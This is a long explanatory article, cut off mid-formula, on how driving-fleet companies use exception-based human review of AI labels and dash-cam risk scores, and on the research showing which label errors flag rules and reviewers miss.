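# Human review of AI labels and risk scores in driving fleets: why checking only the exceptions misses errors

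## How fleet driving data is labelled, scored and checked

Companies that develop self-driving cars record far more video than their staff could watch. So do the companies and public agencies that run trucks, buses and delivery vans with onboard cameras. Both groups use AI to analyse the video. Developers need labels, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", to train and test a perception model, the software that recognises what is on the road. Fleet operators want to know who is driving badly, and usually get a score for each driver.

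Companies usually check AI outputs through verification by exception, which means they accept the outputs by default and use a rule to select some for a person to review. This saves a lot of work, but it catches an error only if the rule selects the wrong output and the reviewer notices the mistake.

### From a street recording to a training label

Suppose a test car films a cyclist on a city street while its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, records her shape in three dimensions. The developer's labelling model then processes the recording and proposes a label for her, called a pre-label. It includes a bounding box, which is a rectangle (in 3D, a cuboid) that fits tightly around her, and a class label, "cyclist". It also includes a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model favours its answer, perhaps 0.97 for a cyclist in full daylight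 and 0.41 for one half hidden behind a van. A track number links the boxes for the same cyclist from one moment to the next. According to *Foundation4D* (2026), the automatic labels in NVIDIA's driving data give the position, size, class and track number of each 3D box.

The flag rule then determines which pre-labels go to a reviewer. The simplest rule is a threshold, where any pre-label scoring under 0.5, for example, goes to a person. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes the rule used by Xiaomi's electric-car division. Xiaomi's model pre-labels new data in batches, and people review labels based on the model's confidence, the difficulty of the scene and whether models disagree. Xiaomi also samples the automatic labels by category and scenario, so a label that no rule flagged still has some chance of being checked. It then uses the labels that people confirm to train both the driving model and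 the labelling model that proposed them.

Engineers use other recordings to test models, comparing a model's answers with the ground truth, meaning the labels they treat as correct. Ground truth is normally just somebody's earlier label, so it can be wrong. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) carefully relabelled images from KITTI, a driving benchmark, and scored the original labels against their new ones. They used intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 100%, and a box of the right size that sits a tenth of its width too far to the left scores about 82%. The original KITTI labels averaged 84.7% and a detector's raw output averaged 86.9%, so the model's boxes matched the new labels better than the published ground truth did.

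Two further measures describe a detector as a whole. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If ten pedestrians are on a crossing and a model draws eight boxes, six of them on actual pedestrians, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The two can differ widely. *Human-AI Collaboration for Improving the Identification of Cars for Autonomous Driving*, by Gamboa, Libreros and colleagues, reports a 2022 test of the off-the-shelf detector YOLOv3 on 399 road images. Its precision was 96%, but it found only 55% of the cars. At night it found only 32%, with a precision of 99%.

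A single label can go wrong in three ways. An object can be missing from the labels, such as a pedestrian with no box. A box can be misplaced, so that it cuts off a pedestrian's legs or includes the pushchair next to her. Or the class can be wrong, as in Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' example of a cyclist labelled "tram". Phantom objects, such as a reflection in a shop window labelled "pedestrian", also count as wrong classes, since the right class would have been "nothing". A reviewer can spot the cyclist labelled "tram" fairly easily. A slightly misplaced box is much harder to spot, and the confidence score doesn't help, because a detector can give a cyclist a high score while drawing her box in the wrong place. When a pedestrian is missing, there is no box for the reviewer to check.

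### From a dash-cam clip to a driver's score

A delivery van driver brakes hard at a junction. The dash cam and its software detect the braking and upload a short clip, called a risk event. The next step depends on the supplier and on what the fleet pays for.

Samsara, a large supplier of dash cams and fleet software, offers fleets with 500 or more vehicles an add-on service in which its own reviewers do the first check. Crashes, phone use and blocked cameras go straight to the fleet's inbox. Every other event goes to a reviewer, who sends it to the fleet or dismisses it within 24 hours. The reviewers work from written definitions. For instance, braking counts as harsh if the van slows by at least 16 mph within two seconds. They also supply context that the trigger lacks. Lytx, a competitor, gives the example of a lane departure that looks like distracted driving until a reviewer notices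 that roadworks forced everyone to swerve.

A manager at the fleet then opens the event. Samsara's review screen shows the label, an AI-written summary and the driver's current safety score next to the video, which typically lasts 5 to 10 seconds for a distraction event. The manager can confirm the event, send it to coaching, or dismiss it for reasons that include an incorrect detection. Fleets can automate part of this with settings that send lower-priority events to drivers and keep higher-priority ones for managers.

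The event then counts toward the driver's risk score. Samsara starts from 100 and subtracts points for each type of behaviour. For harsh braking and most other events, the deduction is the number of events times a weight, divided by the thousands of miles driven. If a fleet set the weight at 10 (an invented figure), one harsh-braking event in 2,000 miles would lower the score by 5 points, to 95. The same event in 500 miles would lower it by 20. False detections are deducted in the same way as real ones, so a single mistake lowers the score more for drivers who cover fewer miles. Motive's *Safety Score* likewise subtracts the summed impact of behaviours from 100, and Motive also has a team of people who validate events.

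According to Samsara's table of event statuses, a new event enters the inbox as "Needs Review" and affects the score unless someone dismisses it, so the AI's detection stands by default. However, Samsara advises fleets never to base decisions about pay, hours or firing on the score alone.

### Why nobody checks everything

Road scenes show most clearly how long manual labelling takes. Joe Yuan of PlusAI, a self-driving truck company that also sells labelled data, puts conventional manual labelling at "hundreds of seconds per frame" in *Closing the Ground-Truth Gap in Physical AI* (2026). He has a product to sell, but the order of magnitude is believable for a street full of parked cars. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes an NVIDIA collection of about 3.1 million clips, each 20 seconds long and filmed by seven cameras at once. Labelling just one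 instant per second would mean 62 million instants. At 200 seconds each, the work would take about 3.4 million hours, or some 1,700 people working full-time for a year.

Pre-labels save time on each image, but not enough to make reviewing every image practical. Participants in the experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues spent about 25 seconds on an image when they only had to review and correct a detector's boxes. The same 62 million instants, seen through seven cameras, come to 434 million images, and reviewing them all at that pace would take about 3 million hours, or roughly 1,500 working years. So a developer who can't afford to label everything probably can't afford to check everything either. Verification by exception is appealing because a flag rule that sends 2% of the images to people would cut that work to about 30 working years.

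Dash-cam suppliers make the same argument. In *Lytx unveils agentic AI features for its all-in-one platforms*, the trucking magazine CCJ quotes a Lytx executive asking readers to imagine a human team trying to process a billion video events.

### How much is already automatic

AI systems seem to do most of the bulk labelling and scoring of fleet data, though developers are vague about the share. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which "advanced auto-labelers" categorise fleet data before engineers retrain the models. A separate AI system, the Critic, goes through the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week and picks out poor driving, which leaves the engineers free to work on the most complex cases. This is verification by exception applied to the driving itself. Waymo does not say how many of the automatic labels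 a person looks at.

NVIDIA's public data allows a rough estimate of how much driving footage people have labelled, for one kind of label. The parent dataset of *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* contains 306,152 clips, or 1,700 hours of driving. NCore is a subset of about 1,100 clips with 3D boxes, and NVIDIA lists the labelling method as automatic. For *CASCADE*, human annotators recorded who reacted to whom, and why, in 2,066 clips from the parent dataset, which is about 11.5 hours, or 0.7% of the total. A classifier had narrowed the parent dataset to some 30,000 eventful candidates before people annotated any of the final set.

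*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes another NVIDIA model, reports that humans verified around 10% of the labels. These labels are written explanations of driving decisions ("slow down because the lead car is braking") rather than boxes, so the figure doesn't apply directly to labels for pedestrians and traffic cones. The labels that people made got the closest human scrutiny. A second annotator checks every one, and experienced auditors examine another 10–20% of them. For the automatic labels, NVIDIA relied on a curated sample of 2,000, which the language model GPT-5 graded in 92% agreement with human graders. NVIDIA also names GPT-5 as an example of the models that wrote the automatic labels, so the grader may miss the same errors as the labeller.

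Tesla's practice is harder to establish from recent documents. Yuan, writing as a competitor, calls Tesla's automatic labelling operation one of the largest in the industry and points to the company's AI Day presentations, which showed 3D labels computed offline from several trips past the same place. Yuan's company, PlusAI, reports that about 98% of its machine-made labels pass on first inspection, at ten times the speed of manual work. PlusAI judges the labels against its internal quality criteria, so the 98% is an acceptance rate and doesn't measure how many accepted labels are correct.

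*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) reports that, for the KITScenes dataset, people check automatic labels for traffic signs but draw the map's lanes by hand, with software support, because reliable automatic labelling of maps "remains an open problem".

### What a reviewer actually does

"Human review" covers three quite different jobs.

A person can create a label from scratch. For *CARD* (2026), a dataset of rough roads, annotators took a random 40% of the selected images and drew boxes around every pothole and speed bump they could clearly see. The images had no existing markings, so the annotators had to find the objects themselves.

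The CARD team trained a detector on those hand-made labels, ran it on the other 60% of the images, and had people review and fix the results. Correcting these pre-labels differs from labelling by hand because the reviewer starts from the model's answer. This is quicker, but it increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset for unusual driving situations, has one expert review the model's pre-labels and a second audit the result, but its documentation says that human verification "reduces, but cannot eliminate" systematic bias from the labelling model.

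The narrowest job is to answer yes or no about one clip that the AI has already selected. A Samsara reviewer who raises or dismisses an event is mostly doing this, although reviewers can also add labels. Even a correct answer can't reveal that the camera missed the same driver talking on the phone an hour earlier.

In a study by Gamboa and colleagues, asking people outright to search for what the model missed only partly fixed this. Crowdworkers saw the detector's boxes and had the sole task of adding the missing cars. They found 45% of the missing cars overall, and 29% in the daylight city scenes, where cars stood parked in long rows. Their work raised the share of all cars labelled from 55% to 75%, which still left one car in four without a label.

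### Where an error can survive

Errors can first go uncaught at selection, when a flag rule picks which model outputs to send to a reviewer. Flag recall measures the share of all model errors that the rule sends. If the model misses a pedestrian, there is no box and therefore no confidence score, so a simple threshold cannot flag the error.

An error can also survive review if a reviewer sees it and approves it anyway. The catch rate is the share of the errors reviewers see that they correct. Multiplying it by flag recall gives the share of all errors that the process removes. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 wrong labels, flag recall is 30% and the catch rate is 80%. Reviewers see 300 errors, correct 240 and approve 60. Even perfect reviewers would correct only those 60 more, because the other 700 errors never reach them.

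In the dash-cam pipeline, an error that review misses quickly takes points off a driver's score. In the perception pipeline, it can spread to other labels and models. At Xiaomi, labels that people have confirmed train the next version of the labelling model, so an approved mistake may come back in later batches as a pre-label. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that train the smaller ones on the vehicle, which could also pass errors on. If the label with the missing cyclist is in the test set, the test doesn't penalise a model that fails to detect her and counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

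## Errors that are never sent to a reviewer

Flag recall and the catch rate together determine what share of the model's errors remain after review. If e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, r the flag recall and c the catch rate, review lowers the error rate by erc, to e(1 − rc).

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and 20,000 are wrong, so e is 2%. If r is 0.6, reviewers see 12,000 of the errors. If c is 0.8, they correct 9,600 of those and approve 2,400. Together with the 8,000 errors they never saw, 10,400 remain. Perfect reviewers would reduce that total to 8,000, but a better flag rule, with r at 0.8, would reduce it to 7,200 with the same reviewers as before. The company can't do this calculation without knowing r, and to estimate r, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs that the rule didn't flag.

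The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add when they sometimes change a correct label to a wrong one. It also leaves out missed objects, which aren't outputs and so aren't among the 20,000. The detector that Gamboa and colleagues tested had a precision of 96% and a recall of 55%. On streets with 1,000 cars, it would draw about 573 boxes, 23 of them wrong. Reviewers who checked every box and corrected all 23 would still leave 450 cars without a label. So a developer has to measure missed objects as a share of the objects actually present, and calculate a separate flag recall and catch rate for them.

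### Confidence thresholds

The hard part of using a confidence threshold is choosing it. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) describes a common procedure. People label a small batch of data, and engineers train a model on it. They run the model on a separate set of human-labelled examples and look for a score above which it is accurate enough, say 99% right. The model then labels all the new items that score above that threshold, and the rest wait for another round of human labelling and training.

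Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed this procedure mathematically and found that even a seemingly bad model can label a reasonable share of the data accurately, since it only has to be right where it is confident. But setting a confidence threshold that guarantees the quality of those labels can require a prohibitive amount of human-labelled data.

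Even a well-chosen confidence cutoff lets errors through. If 99% of the labels above it are right, no one reviews the 1% that are wrong. Some of these errors may score so high that raising the cutoff slightly wouldn't catch them. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports mistakes in a lidar detector's output with confidence scores as high as 95%. Misplaced bounding boxes with high scores also skip review.

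A detector produces many low-scoring candidate detections, and its software deletes those below a minimum score before anyone applies a flag rule. A half-hidden pedestrian who scores 0.05 may be among them. Engineers can lower the minimum to recover the detection, but they will also get many more false ones. Some roadside cameras discard images immediately, which leaves nothing to recheck.

### Disagreement between models or sensors

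Running a second model on the same scene can reveal objects that the first one missed. Engineers pair up the boxes that overlap and flag whatever only one model found. The comparison also works between sensors, and *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) gives the example of radar and camera detections that don't match.

A rule that sends a reviewer only the cases where two models disagree will miss the mistakes both models make. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe a picture in which two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bike, and neither finds a dog. The rule would flag the bike, correctly accept the person, and miss the dog. They also make the formal point that no way of combining the detectors' votes can correct an error that all of them share. A vote can therefore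 get right, at most, the objects that at least one detector got right, which is two-thirds of the objects in this picture.

Two detectors often miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the driving dataset nuScenes and checked both against 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera alone found 8.6%, lidar alone found 22.4%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. A rule that flags only disagreements would therefore have flagged 31.0% of the objects and missed the 31.2% that neither detector found. The camera model missed 53.6% of the objects, and comparing it with the lidar model would have revealed only about two in five of those misses.

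Cao and colleagues found that the share of objects that both detectors missed rose from 5.2% within 10 metres of the car to 58.3% beyond 50 metres. Both detectors missed 46.0% of bicycles and 37.1% of pedestrians, compared with 23.0% of cars. The researchers were studying when each sensor fails, not testing a flag rule. They counted a badly placed box as a miss and ignored detections that scored under 0.3. A good offline labelling model would probably share fewer misses with its checker, but small and distant objects would likely still be the hardest to detect.

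Two models are most likely to share mistakes if they are near copies of each other. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* criticises earlier work on disagreement for often comparing models with the same architecture and training data. Some systems also discard disagreements between models. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), four lidar networks that differ only in their random starting points vote on each car, and the system keeps a detection only if at least three of them drew a box. The system discards a car that only two networks found, although a flag rule could have flagged it for checking.

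### Consistency over time

A real truck doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second or double in length, so sudden changes in a label are suspicious. Engineers can write checks by hand, such as one that flags a box that flickers on and off. Kang and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute built Fixy, a system that instead learns what is normal from existing labels.

Fixy first links boxes that overlap from one moment to the next into a track, the path of a single object. It then scores how plausible the track is, based on how often each class of object had a given size and speed in past labels. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model detected a truck at two successive moments. The two box volumes, about 45 cubic metres each, get likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed of 2 metres per second gets 0.21. The track's score is the average of the logarithms of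 these three likelihoods, −1.17, and is meaningful only relative to the scores of other tracks.

Fixy looks for objects that human labellers missed by discarding every track that already has a human label and ranking the rest from most to least plausible. A steady track with the size and speed of a truck but no human label is probably a truck that a labeller missed. Fixy looks for a model's mistakes by ranking the least plausible tracks first.

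Kang and colleagues tested Fixy in 2022 on 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and on internal data. Professional vendors had labelled and vetted both. The Lyft labels had errors in 32 of the 46 scenes, and Fixy's top ten suggestions included at least one error in each of those 32. About 69% of the top-ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32–39% for a hand-written consistency check. In one 15-second internal scene, a careful audit found 24 objects that the vendor had missed completely, and Fixy found 18 of them. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second and close to the car, that both the vendor and the first internal audit had missed.

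An error that stays the same over time can still go unflagged. If the model misses a parked van in every frame, there is no track to score. If it labels a life-sized figure on a billboard "pedestrian" for ten seconds, the track looks steady. Fixy as tested also dropped tracks with only one or two boxes, which removed a lot of noise but also any real object that the model detected only once or twice.

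### Training loss

A model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Training lowers the overall loss, but some labels still have a high loss afterwards, and some of those labels are wrong.

Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, tested loss inspection first on planted errors. They deleted, moved or changed the class of some labels in the driving dataset BDD100k, and added others where there was no object. Loss inspection ranked a planted error above a false alarm about 96% of the time, compared with 77–87% for ranking by the detector's confidence. When they also planted errors in 20% of the training labels, loss inspection's figure fell only to 92–93%.

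Schubert and colleagues then inspected the 200 highest-loss suggestions for the original labels of several datasets. On KITTI they found 96 real errors: 75 boxes with no visible object in them, often because something such as a bus blocked the view, 17 misplaced boxes and 4 wrong classes. None was a missing object. The top 200 for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, also contained no missing objects, although they had noticed that these were the dataset's most common error. When they restricted the search to places without a label, the top 200 contained 175 missing objects. A reviewer with time for 200 suggestions would have seen all 175 or none, depending on how the ranking was set up.

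Loss can also miss errors that follow a pattern, which is a more basic weakness. Tests with planted errors don't reveal it because those errors are random, and a model learns regular mistakes more easily than random ones. If annotators always label cargo bikes "motorcycle", the model will learn to do the same, and the loss on those labels will be low. The clearest evidence comes from another field, the classification of scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a set of 400,000 documents whose label errors are frequent and follow a pattern. Models trained on the set learn the wrong convention and are confident in the wrong labels, so the paper concludes that measuring the error rate requires human review.

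### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so a developer can show it a box and ask whether there is a van inside and whether the box fits. Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tried this at Mercedes-Benz in *AutoVDC*. A conventional detector first flags labels in the dataset that don't match its own boxes, and the vision-language model then judges each flagged case.

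Vasa and colleagues planted errors in about 30% of a set of KITTI labels. GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes that reached it but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. Gemini Flash 2.0 caught 96% and 65%, respectively. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model caught 14% of misplaced boxes at first, and 90% after training on examples with written explanations. These models are old, and newer ones may well judge boxes better without special training.

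A better judge wouldn't recover the errors that the first stage misses, though. On a second dataset, nuImages, Vasa and colleagues used a detector trained on labels with 15% planted errors. It flagged 86% of the errors in the test labels, and the trained Llama model confirmed 89% of those, so the whole system found 77%. As with a human reviewer, the share found is flag recall times catch rate. Even a perfect judge would have missed the 14% that the detector didn't flag. Vasa and colleagues also warn that the detector may learn a dataset's repeated errors and then fail to flag them, as happened with the scanned documents.

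When run on KITTI's original labels, with no errors deliberately added, the system flagged 71 labels, of which 39 were wrong. Most of the wrong labels were boxes around objects completely hidden by something else, similar to the errors at the top of the loss ranking.

A checker can also be right when a test marks it wrong. *ClipGrader* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained to grade how well boxes fit objects in COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. In many of the cases where the model disagreed with the existing label, the label was ambiguous or mistaken, so tests that treat existing labels as correct understate how good such checkers are.

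### How much was missing from four public datasets

To know which errors all these rules miss, someone has to label the images again without relying on the rules. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* for the street datasets KITTI and Cityscapes, and for COCO and Pascal VOC. The work took 5,000 hours of paid annotation.

For each image and each class, one annotator marked every possible object with a single point, including doubtful ones. Two more annotators then saw these points and added any that were missing. Next, one person drew a box around each marked object and another checked it. At least 11 people then chose the class of each boxed object, which shows how much people agree on it. Finally, experts removed duplicates. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators instead kept the original boxes and only added new ones.

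Experts then searched 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for objects missing from the old labels and from the new ones.

| Dataset | Visible objects missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels are clearly better but far from complete, even though three people looked for each class in each image. The new labels also omit some objects that the original labels included. The researchers reviewed 849 KITTI boxes that appeared only in the original labels and judged that 594 belonged in the dataset.

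The 41.5% for KITTI includes both oversights and objects left unlabelled on purpose. KITTI's makers marked parts of many images as "don't care" regions and deliberately did not label the objects there, but Penquitt and colleagues counted every visible object, including those in these regions. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. The counts below combine the training and validation images, and the percentages compare the missing objects with KITTI's 39,597 original labels.

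| Which missing KITTI objects count | Number | Relative to original labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 57% |
| Only outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 17% |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| At least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, and at least 80% agreement on the class | 397 | 1.0% |

So the original annotators missed few large, obvious objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing objects are the main kind of label error in all four datasets, but this also depends on which objects are counted. When the count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with 80% agreement, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones on KITTI (2,174 to 961, including "don't care" regions), COCO and Pascal VOC, but not on Cityscapes. Wrong classes are the kind of error that vision-language models catch most easily, but they are the rarest kind in all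 four datasets.

KITTI's "don't care" regions also provide an unplanned test of what models learn from omissions. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and avoiding false alarms. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 78.5 against those labels but only 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had no training on KITTI's labels, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones. RT-DETR had apparently learned to omit the same objects as KITTI's labels. When the researchers retrained it on the new labels, its score rose by 34 points against them and fell by 44 against the original ones.

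### How error finders did on real errors

Penquitt and colleagues could also use the new labels to test error finders, which are programs that compare a detector's boxes with the existing labels and flag likely errors in them. Earlier tests had relied mainly on planted errors or small manual checks.

One option is to review every detector box that doesn't match a label. With Grounding DINO's minimum score lowered to 0.01, this covered 99.99% of KITTI's label errors, but only 1.8% of the suggestions, or about one in 56, were real errors. The test accepted any suggestion that overlapped an error by 10%, so some of the matches may be luck. A detector trained on KITTI's own labels covered only 62% of the errors at the same minimum score, so a reviewer would never see the other 38%, however its boxes were ranked.

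A developer has to rank the suggestions and choose where to stop checking them. Penquitt and colleagues compared the methods at the cutoff that best balanced errors found against false alarms. The simplest method, which ranks mismatches by the detector's confidence, did best on all four datasets. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, about the same as the flag recall of 0.6 in the worked example, and 57% of its suggestions were right. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right.

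Loss inspection did very well on planted errors, but it found 25% of the real errors on KITTI, and only 21% of its suggestions were right. It trailed confidence ranking partly because it doesn't work with Grounding DINO and had to use a different detector. When confidence ranking used that detector too, it found 30% of the errors on KITTI, a much smaller lead. The best method also depends on the kind of error. For larger and clearer errors on KITTI, it was MetaDetect, which trains a second model to predict whether each box is right and found 48% of them.

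Planted errors may still be useful for training. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) presents an error finder that learns from planted errors and outperforms earlier methods on real ones as well. Penquitt and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

Missing labels matter most for pedestrians, and an earlier study looked only at that class. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Excluding "don't care" regions, people under 25 pixels tall and doubtful cases, they found 97 overlooked pedestrians and 109 badly placed boxes, together about 18% of the labels that should have been there. Without these exclusions, the share was 49%.

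They then tested how many of these errors two detectors could reveal. Of 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels (this time including the "don't care" regions), one detector proposed a box for 260 and the other for 186, so the second left an error finder with nothing to rank for 44% of them. With no minimum height, up to 66% went unfound. Human checking that used only a single question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers found that low-quality checking of this kind added more errors than it removed.

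One way to catch objects that have no box is to flag the whole image. *LFA* (2026) describes a second network that uses the detector's internal activity to predict whether the detector has missed an object in the current frame. This network is trained on frames where the detector missed a labelled object, so its training doesn't cover objects that are also missing from the labels. A reviewer who receives a flagged frame still has to find the missed object in it.

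## How seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer's answer

Suppose a flag rule sends a reviewer a wrong pre-label, such as a distant cyclist labelled "pedestrian", and she looks at it for two seconds and approves it. Leaving a wrong model output unchanged is called undercorrection, and every such approval lowers the catch rate. How to prevent it depends on why she approved the label.

### Four reasons to approve a wrong label

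A reviewer who approves the label "pedestrian" for a cyclist may have anchored on the model's answer, meaning that she stayed close to the first answer she saw. Having read "pedestrian", she looks for a head and legs, finds them, and stops before she notices the wheels. Or she may trust the system because it has been right all morning. She may also be saving effort, because approving takes one click and correcting takes several. Or the image may be ambiguous. If the cyclist is 15 pixels tall, many people who never saw the model's answer would have answered "pedestrian" too.

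A log of the reviewer's clicks looks the same in all four cases, but an experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. To measure ambiguity, the experimenter shows the same objects to other people without the pre-label. If 40% of them also answer "pedestrian", the image alone explains an approval rate of 40%, and only approvals above that rate need another explanation. To test for effort, the experimenter makes correcting harder or easier without changing the images or pre-labels. If trust is the cause, approvals should fall after reviewers see the system make mistakes, and people who like AI should approve more than people who don't.

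Anchoring is the hardest to isolate. It should persist even when correcting takes no extra work and the reviewer has no reason to trust the source, for instance because she knows that a random number generator picked the proposal. It should also affect the corrections reviewers make, so a reviewer who anchors on a badly placed box will tend to move it in the right direction but not far enough.

Anchoring, trust and saving effort count as automation bias when they lead a reviewer to check too little. Ambiguity does not count, because more checking may not reveal what a 15-pixel shape is.

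### An experiment on effort, trust and first impressions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these explanations on 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They modelled the wrong figures on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

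The researchers varied three things and assigned workers at random to one of the eight combinations:

- Some workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right. They also had answers from 1,230 of the workers to a survey, taken a week earlier, about attitudes to AI and automation.

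Workers who had to type the correct figure approved more of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' demographics, attitudes and time on the task, but they still rejected fewer figures. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to save work as weak. Effort may not be the whole explanation, because a worker who has to type the right figure must first find it, and the search may show her that the figure she doubted was correct.

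Correcting the labels on a road image can add more work than that. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI, their annotators took about 2 seconds to answer a question about an object's class and about 7 seconds to draw or check a box. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether the suggested labels are right and another fix the rejected ones. For the first group, rejecting a label would then take no more work than approving it.

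The accuracy of the first three figures had no clear effect on how workers treated the rest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that trust plays a part, because three examples are few. A reviewer who has seen a labelling model get thousands of cars right has much more reason to rely on it. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because workers were already trying their best or thought £0.75 was too small or too hard to win.

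Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who viewed AI more favourably approved more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Workers who hadn't taken the attitude survey performed about as well as the half of surveyed workers who viewed AI more favourably. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in some other way that makes them better checkers.

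Whether workers caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on the typing requirement. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% when they had to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Road labels can also depend on rules, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle is a "cyclist" or a "pedestrian". A reviewer who doesn't know the rule may approve a wrong label even after checking it carefully. The workers also spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a supervisor couldn't have used review times to find where they were making mistakes.

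Reading tables isn't a visual search task, so these results may not carry over to road scenes. The 120-person trial by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used driving images, but it tested visual cues that direct reviewers' attention. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure how many wrong approvals the suggestions caused.

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants with and without AI recommendations. Participants showed little bias when they chose on their own. When they saw recommendations from a simulated AI with a severe bias, they followed its picks about 90% of the time, which the applicants alone can't explain. However, choosing an applicant leaves more room for opinion than labeling a vehicle does.

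### The same objects with and without a proposed class

Penquitt and colleagues made a similar comparison with images, including street scenes. In their usual procedure, annotators saw a box and a question such as "Is the object in the box a car?" They clicked "car" if they agreed and chose another class if they didn't. The proposed class came from the person who had first marked the object, not from a model.

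To check whether the question influenced the answers, the researchers took 1,000 objects from each dataset and from each of 11 groups of COCO classes. Eleven other annotators named each object without seeing a proposed class. The table shows the average share of answers that named the proposed class, for the three other datasets and four of the COCO groups.

| Objects | Without proposal | With proposal | Change in percentage points |
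|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 |
| COCO, electronics | 86.8% | 94.6% | +7.8 |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |

Reviewers' answers clearly shifted towards the proposed class for Pascal VOC and several COCO groups, most of all kitchen objects. Of the street-scene datasets, KITTI showed no such shift on average, and Cityscapes showed a small one, much smaller than for cups and bowls. For many individual objects in Cityscapes, answers moved away from the proposed class.

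These figures measure the proposal's influence rather than error, since it may have swayed some annotators to the right answer. The task without a proposal also mixed objects of all classes, so that annotators couldn't settle into clicking the same answer, and it took about twice as long. The slower, more varied work may explain part of the change.

Penquitt and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are, but their results suggest that something else matters too. Without a proposal, annotators chose the expected class about equally often for COCO's people (88.3%) and electronics (86.8%), yet the proposal affected only the electronics labels. A developer therefore can't predict the bias for a new set of road labels just from how much people disagree about them, and would need to compare labels made with and without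 proposals on its own images.

### Clear and ambiguous road objects

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, give a formula that separates an image's ambiguity from the pull of a proposal. They used four sets of images, none of them from driving, that people had labelled both with and without proposals. Let P be the share of people who would choose a class unaided, and A the share who choose it when it is the proposal. Leaving out a small adjustment at the top of the scale, they found that

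A = δ + (1 − δ)P

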